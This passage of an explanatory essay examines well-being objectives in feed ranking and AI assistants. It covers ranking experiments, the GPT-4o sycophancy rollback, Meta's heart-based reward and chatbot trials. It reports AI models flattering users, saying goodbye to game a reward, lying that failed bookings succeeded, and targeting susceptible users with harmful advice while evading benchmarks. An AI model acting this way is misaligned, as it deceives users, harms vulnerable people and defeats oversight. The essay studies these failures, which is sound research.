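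The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group, in standard deviations (SD). An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation | User experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
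| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades.

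User experience worsened by 0.038 SD. This index measures whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them negatively or come across content they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which both added posts from accounts people might not follow. A company that judged these rankers by IEEE 7010's domains would have to weigh a small gain for the community against a small loss for the user, and the standard doesn't specify how.

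The researchers report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that a platform can have a healthier feed without reducing the time users spend on it. These figures warrant some caution because the results for the two bridging rankers alone are almost identical to those for all five. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, and the simple average of the five separate effects on X is a rise of only about 0.13 minutes.

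The experiment measured well-being with the World Health Organization's five-item index, which asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and found their days interesting. In the paper's supplement, the combined effect of all five rankers is −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019, from 12,727 survey responses. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.040 to +0.034 SD. These figures make an average improvement of 0.05 SD unlikely, but one of 0.02 SD is quite possible.

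The experiment might understate what a platform could achieve, for several reasons. The extension worked only on computers, not phones, and participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites combined on their computers. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January. More people answered the survey just before the election, but by then three of the rankers had been running for less than five weeks, and for about two weeks at most on Facebook. The experiment also couldn't change what politicians and publishers chose to write.

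### How large an experiment on well-being has to be

Well-being is a noisy signal because people's answers also depend on their health, work, family and last night's sleep, and these differences between people are much larger than the effect of a new ranking. Well-being is also slow to change, and the survey questions cover a period of weeks. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms typically test a new feature for one to two weeks before launch. That is long enough to count clicks, but it barely covers the period that a well-being question asks about.

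Experiments in which people give up social media altogether indicate how large an effect to expect from changing how feeds rank posts. In the largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

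The longer break from Facebook improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 SD. The longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions.

Better ranking could have larger effects than these. People who deactivate lose the benefits of a platform along with its harms, and in this experiment they spent most or all of the time they saved on other apps. The participants were also willing to leave for $25 a week, and the control group also took a week's break. Still, if five more weeks without Facebook improve people's feelings by 0.060 SD, a change in the order of posts could easily have an effect of only 0.04 or 0.02 SD.

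A short calculation gives the number of people needed to detect such an effect. Suppose that an experiment has two equal groups of n people and measures well-being in SD. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect d has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 16/d²

To detect an effect of 0.04 SD, each group needs 16/0.04² = 10,000 people. Halving the effect to 0.02 SD quadruples the number to 40,000, while an effect of 0.3 SD needs only about 180 people per group. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid people to stop using AI for a time, and with 625 recruits they could plan to detect an effect of 0.3 SD.

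By the same arithmetic, the smallest effect on well-being that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could reliably detect was about 0.053 SD (2.8 times its standard error of 0.019). That is nearly as large as the effect of the longer break from Facebook, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

Baseline surveys reduce the number of people an experiment needs. Someone who was cheerful before the experiment will probably be cheerful afterwards, and researchers can subtract the part of the later answer that the earlier one predicts. If the two answers correlate at r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 5,100 people instead of 10,000 to detect an effect of 0.04 SD, and about 20,400 instead of 40,000 for 0.02 SD. The deactivation experiments and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both used baseline surveys,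 and the challenge's standard error already reflects this.

Samples of this size are expensive for outsiders. Recruitment for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000 and required contacting over 250,000 people. A large platform can survey its own users for far less. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook asked 100,000 people about their well-being in a 2018 internal survey to evaluate its recent changes to promote meaningful social interactions. Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without the changes for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

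If the two groups were the same size, that survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 SD. It would have been less sensitive if one group was much smaller, as is common in such tests. The survey is the most direct evidence on whether Facebook's new objective achieved its stated purpose, and it suggests that any average benefit to individual users was very small. It cannot establish the effect on the community, because both groups were reading posts from publishers and parties that had adapted to the new formula.

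Narrow outcomes are easier to change than general well-being. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually alter broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD within one to six months. Average well-being would also barely change if a stream of diet videos seriously harmed someone with an eating disorder but didn't affect most viewers.

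### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, used viewing logs instead of surveys to study a Chinese short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform boosted the reminders for a randomly assigned 10% of its users, and the researchers analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the rest.

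During the campaign week, the boosted group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it showed some users few celebrity videos because it had little evidence that those users liked them. It then collected little new evidence, since people can't respond to videos they never see.

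The campaign interrupted this cycle. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed amount to the score of every reminder for users in the boosted group, which lifted some reminders into their feeds. Each user's boost stopped once one reminder had appeared. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Some people watched the celebrity instead of going to sleep, and the recommender treated this viewing, like any other, as evidence of what they liked. When it next updated its estimates of their tastes, it recommended more celebrity videos and more from categories popular with the same audience, such as games, anime and sports. The boost had ended by then, but the new estimates remained, and people kept watching more.

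Several findings support this account. The categories that gained most had generally appeared often alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change. Neither did the total use of people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

This explanation is incomplete, because the shifts between categories were small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, which seems too little to raise late-night use by 15%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. People did watch a larger share of what it recommended, but the researchers did not observe those choices directly. The reminders might also have worked as advertisements, by making people fonder of the celebrities or the platform. The researchers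 think this is less likely to be the main cause but do not rule it out entirely.

The campaign was meant to improve users' welfare, but the platform still set the recommender's ranking weights according to its business goals. Anything the recommender learned from the reminders therefore helped it keep people watching. Luo and colleagues measured neither sleep nor well-being, and they call the effect on user welfare an open question. People may have enjoyed the better-matched videos and also been more tired the next day, and researchers cannot tell from viewing logs which mattered more to them.

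## AI assistants trained on user approval

Developers of AI assistants, like those of recommender systems, have to choose what to reward during training. Viewing time is a poor guide, since a good answer may take ten seconds to read. Most chatbots instead have buttons for rating a reply, and the ratings cost the developer almost nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on such ratings to the training of its GPT-4o model, and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

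### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

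In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the feedback entered training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the model much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

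Adding a signal for predicted user approval can change which answer scores highest, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the older signals combined and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. If approval is added with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.74. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.02 to 0.98. The order flips at a weight of 0.5, so a company can end up rewarding flattery without anyone there deciding that flattery is good.

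In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each contributed to the problem.

The tests before release had looked good for two reasons. OpenAI's offline tests, which need no users, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which were partly the same kind of signal that had just been added to the model's training. If that signal was misleading as a reward, it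 could also have made the test results misleading.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch had said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good quantitative results and launched it, a decision it later described as wrong.

The company then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

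### How approval differs from time spent

User approval is a better proxy for well-being than time spent in one respect. A product can increase time spent by being hard to leave, while approval is a judgment of a single reply, so a quick, correct answer can get a thumbs-up even if the user spends almost no time on it. But people judge a reply by what they know and feel when they read it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may need a year to find out that the plan was bad.

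*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test of training on approval at Meta. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji from users, and added its predictions to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users then received one of three versions of the chatbot at random. The helpfulness scores come from a separate model trained on expert judgments.

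| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version of the chatbot received 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but its average score for helpfulness was lower. It also said goodbye when nobody was leaving, in one case several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, because saying goodbye often accompanies a pleasant conversation but doesn't make it pleasant. A chatbot trained on time spent would probably have failed in the opposite way, by keeping people talking.

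But approval is partly tied to engagement. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

Another problem is that approval can fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user. The researchers varied this by adding a fixed pattern, at different strengths, to the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

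In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, and people did not find the friendlier versions clearly more helpful at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which are typically used in training, overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. Asking users again after a month would correct part of this error, which supports OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction.

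### Models that single out susceptible users

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what training on user approval could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model on its highest- and lowest-rated replies, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

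Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use when simulated users wanted it to, and when a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. The users couldn't see the failure, so they rated the lie highly.

Williams and colleagues then tested therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the groups apart let it win approval from both, whereas giving everyone sound advice would have lost the approval of the 2%. In further tests, the model learned to distinguish the groups even without being told that anyone was gullible.

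Such a model is hard to detect, since at least 98% of its conversations may look fine. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of their trips.

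These results show what training on bad feedback can do, but the researchers wrote that feedback into the simulation. Real users seem to favour agreement less strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. In the collection where the preference for agreement was strongest, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the collection where it was weakest, the gap was 1.5 points. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

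The averages combine very different results from different groups, though. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Paid annotators from five countries, in a project designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Someone pressing thumbs-up in a private conversation about their own life may be more like the Chatbot Arena visitors than the paid annotators.

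Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, background information of this kind let the model identify susceptible users.

### Principles, evaluations and training objectives

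The GPT-4o case shows why it is important to distinguish what a developer says about well-being from what it tests and rewards. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but no test that could have stopped the release measured it, and the training reward probably encouraged it.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) is a statement of principle that says the company wants to help people thrive "in all the ways you want" and cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits can be a misleading sign, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial the friendlier versions increased people's wish for AI companionship even as people found those versions less appealing. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take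 a break during long sessions, but gave no data on how they affect users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. The company also added emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships or obligations, to its standard tests before release. Such a test can block a model that encourages dependence, but it measures whether replies meet OpenAI's standard, not whether users become less dependent.

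Anthropic has tied its principles more closely to training. It wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Anthropic uses this document to produce training data, so the principle influences the model. But this kind of training rewards replies that fit a description of care and does not take users' later well-being into account.

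Rewarding replies that fit a description of care can also make an assistant too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading instructions, then trained a small model on the grades. Instructions that emphasised a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played it down. The researchers had looked for values that would have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, a developer that rewards "supportive" replies could get some of the flattery it hoped to avoid.

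Outside benchmarks work much like the developers' evaluations. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (Hilliard et al., 2025) contains 1,229 questions in seven areas, including relationships, health, finances, and faith and spirituality, so it implies something like an objective-list theory of welfare. Language models grade the open-ended answers. The total is a geometric mean, which penalises a weak area more than an ordinary average does. A model with 80 points in six areas and 20 in the seventh would average 71 but have a geometric mean of about 66.

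AI judges can agree reasonably well with human ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader for sycophancy matched the majority of human labels in 92% of cases. But even perfect grading of replies would not measure what happened to the people who read them. A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found clear differences between groups in how the chatbot and its users behaved, but no significant differences in how the users fared.

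### Trials of chatbot use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

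In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported several small effects, such as slightly less loneliness among people who used voice. In a revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Smaller effects remain possible, because the trial had about 327 people using each mode and could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.22 SD or more between two modes, not counting the precision gained from baseline surveys.

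In the clearest pattern, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. The trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so something else could explain this pattern. For example, a bad month could make one person both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot than another who started the month equally lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

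A much larger French experiment in 2026 did have such a comparison. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a randomly chosen group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and symptoms of depression and reduced life satisfaction. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the 12,365 participants were split evenly, and that the AI group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family.

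This is the strongest evidence so far that people can enjoy talking to an AI and be worse off for it. However, an experiment of that size can detect an effect of about 0.05 SD, so a statistically clear effect may still be small. The experiment also tested the effect of telling people to have personal conversations, which some would not have chosen to have, rather than the effect of ordinary use for work or information.

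Kirk and colleagues' trial points to a smaller effect or none. After four weeks, the friendlier and colder versions had led to practically the same emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 SD). People assigned to emotional topics did 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. Comparison with a separate group who had used the chatbot only once suggests that the emotional conversations neither harmed nor helped people, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

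*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sycophancy, the behaviour that led to the GPT-4o withdrawal. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD.

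Approval and welfare moved in opposite directions in this study, but the finding needs to be replicated. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and 0.20 SD is about the smallest effect researchers can reliably detect with groups of roughly 340 people. Effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates.

Chatbots may help users more when their designers aim for well-being from the start. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to give support based on psychological research. Over a semester, its users had better moods, less loneliness and a smaller decline in flourishing than the comparison group. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. A purpose-built app can also encourage people to contact others, which may matter more than its conversation. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing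 loneliness* describes an experiment in which first-year students texted daily for two weeks with either a caring chatbot or another student they didn't know. According to Osmonbekov, only those who texted a person became less lonely.

### The charge of paternalism

An adult who asks for encouragement and receives a list of weaknesses may fairly object that the company should not decide what is good for them. Ibrahim and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. They let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

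In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT should be "guiding—not deciding". If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, the model should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This avoids imposing a conclusion, but it also overrides the wishes of a user who wanted a frank opinion. Anthropic's constitution warns against flattery and also treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. It accepts reliance on the model if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This standard is close to a desire theory of welfare that counts only considered desires, which the model has to guess during a conversation.

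Developers can't avoid influencing people, because every model has some default behaviour. They can let users change it, and OpenAI promised a choice of personalities after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But the participants who preferred the sycophantic chatbot chose it after short conversations, without knowing how three weeks of use might affect their satisfaction with friends and family. Developers could answer much of the objection by telling users about that evidence and then letting them choose, if the evidence holds up.

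The case for leaving the final choice to users is stronger when the alternative is a model's own judgment of what is good for them. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied to susceptible users. The model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the users' well-being.
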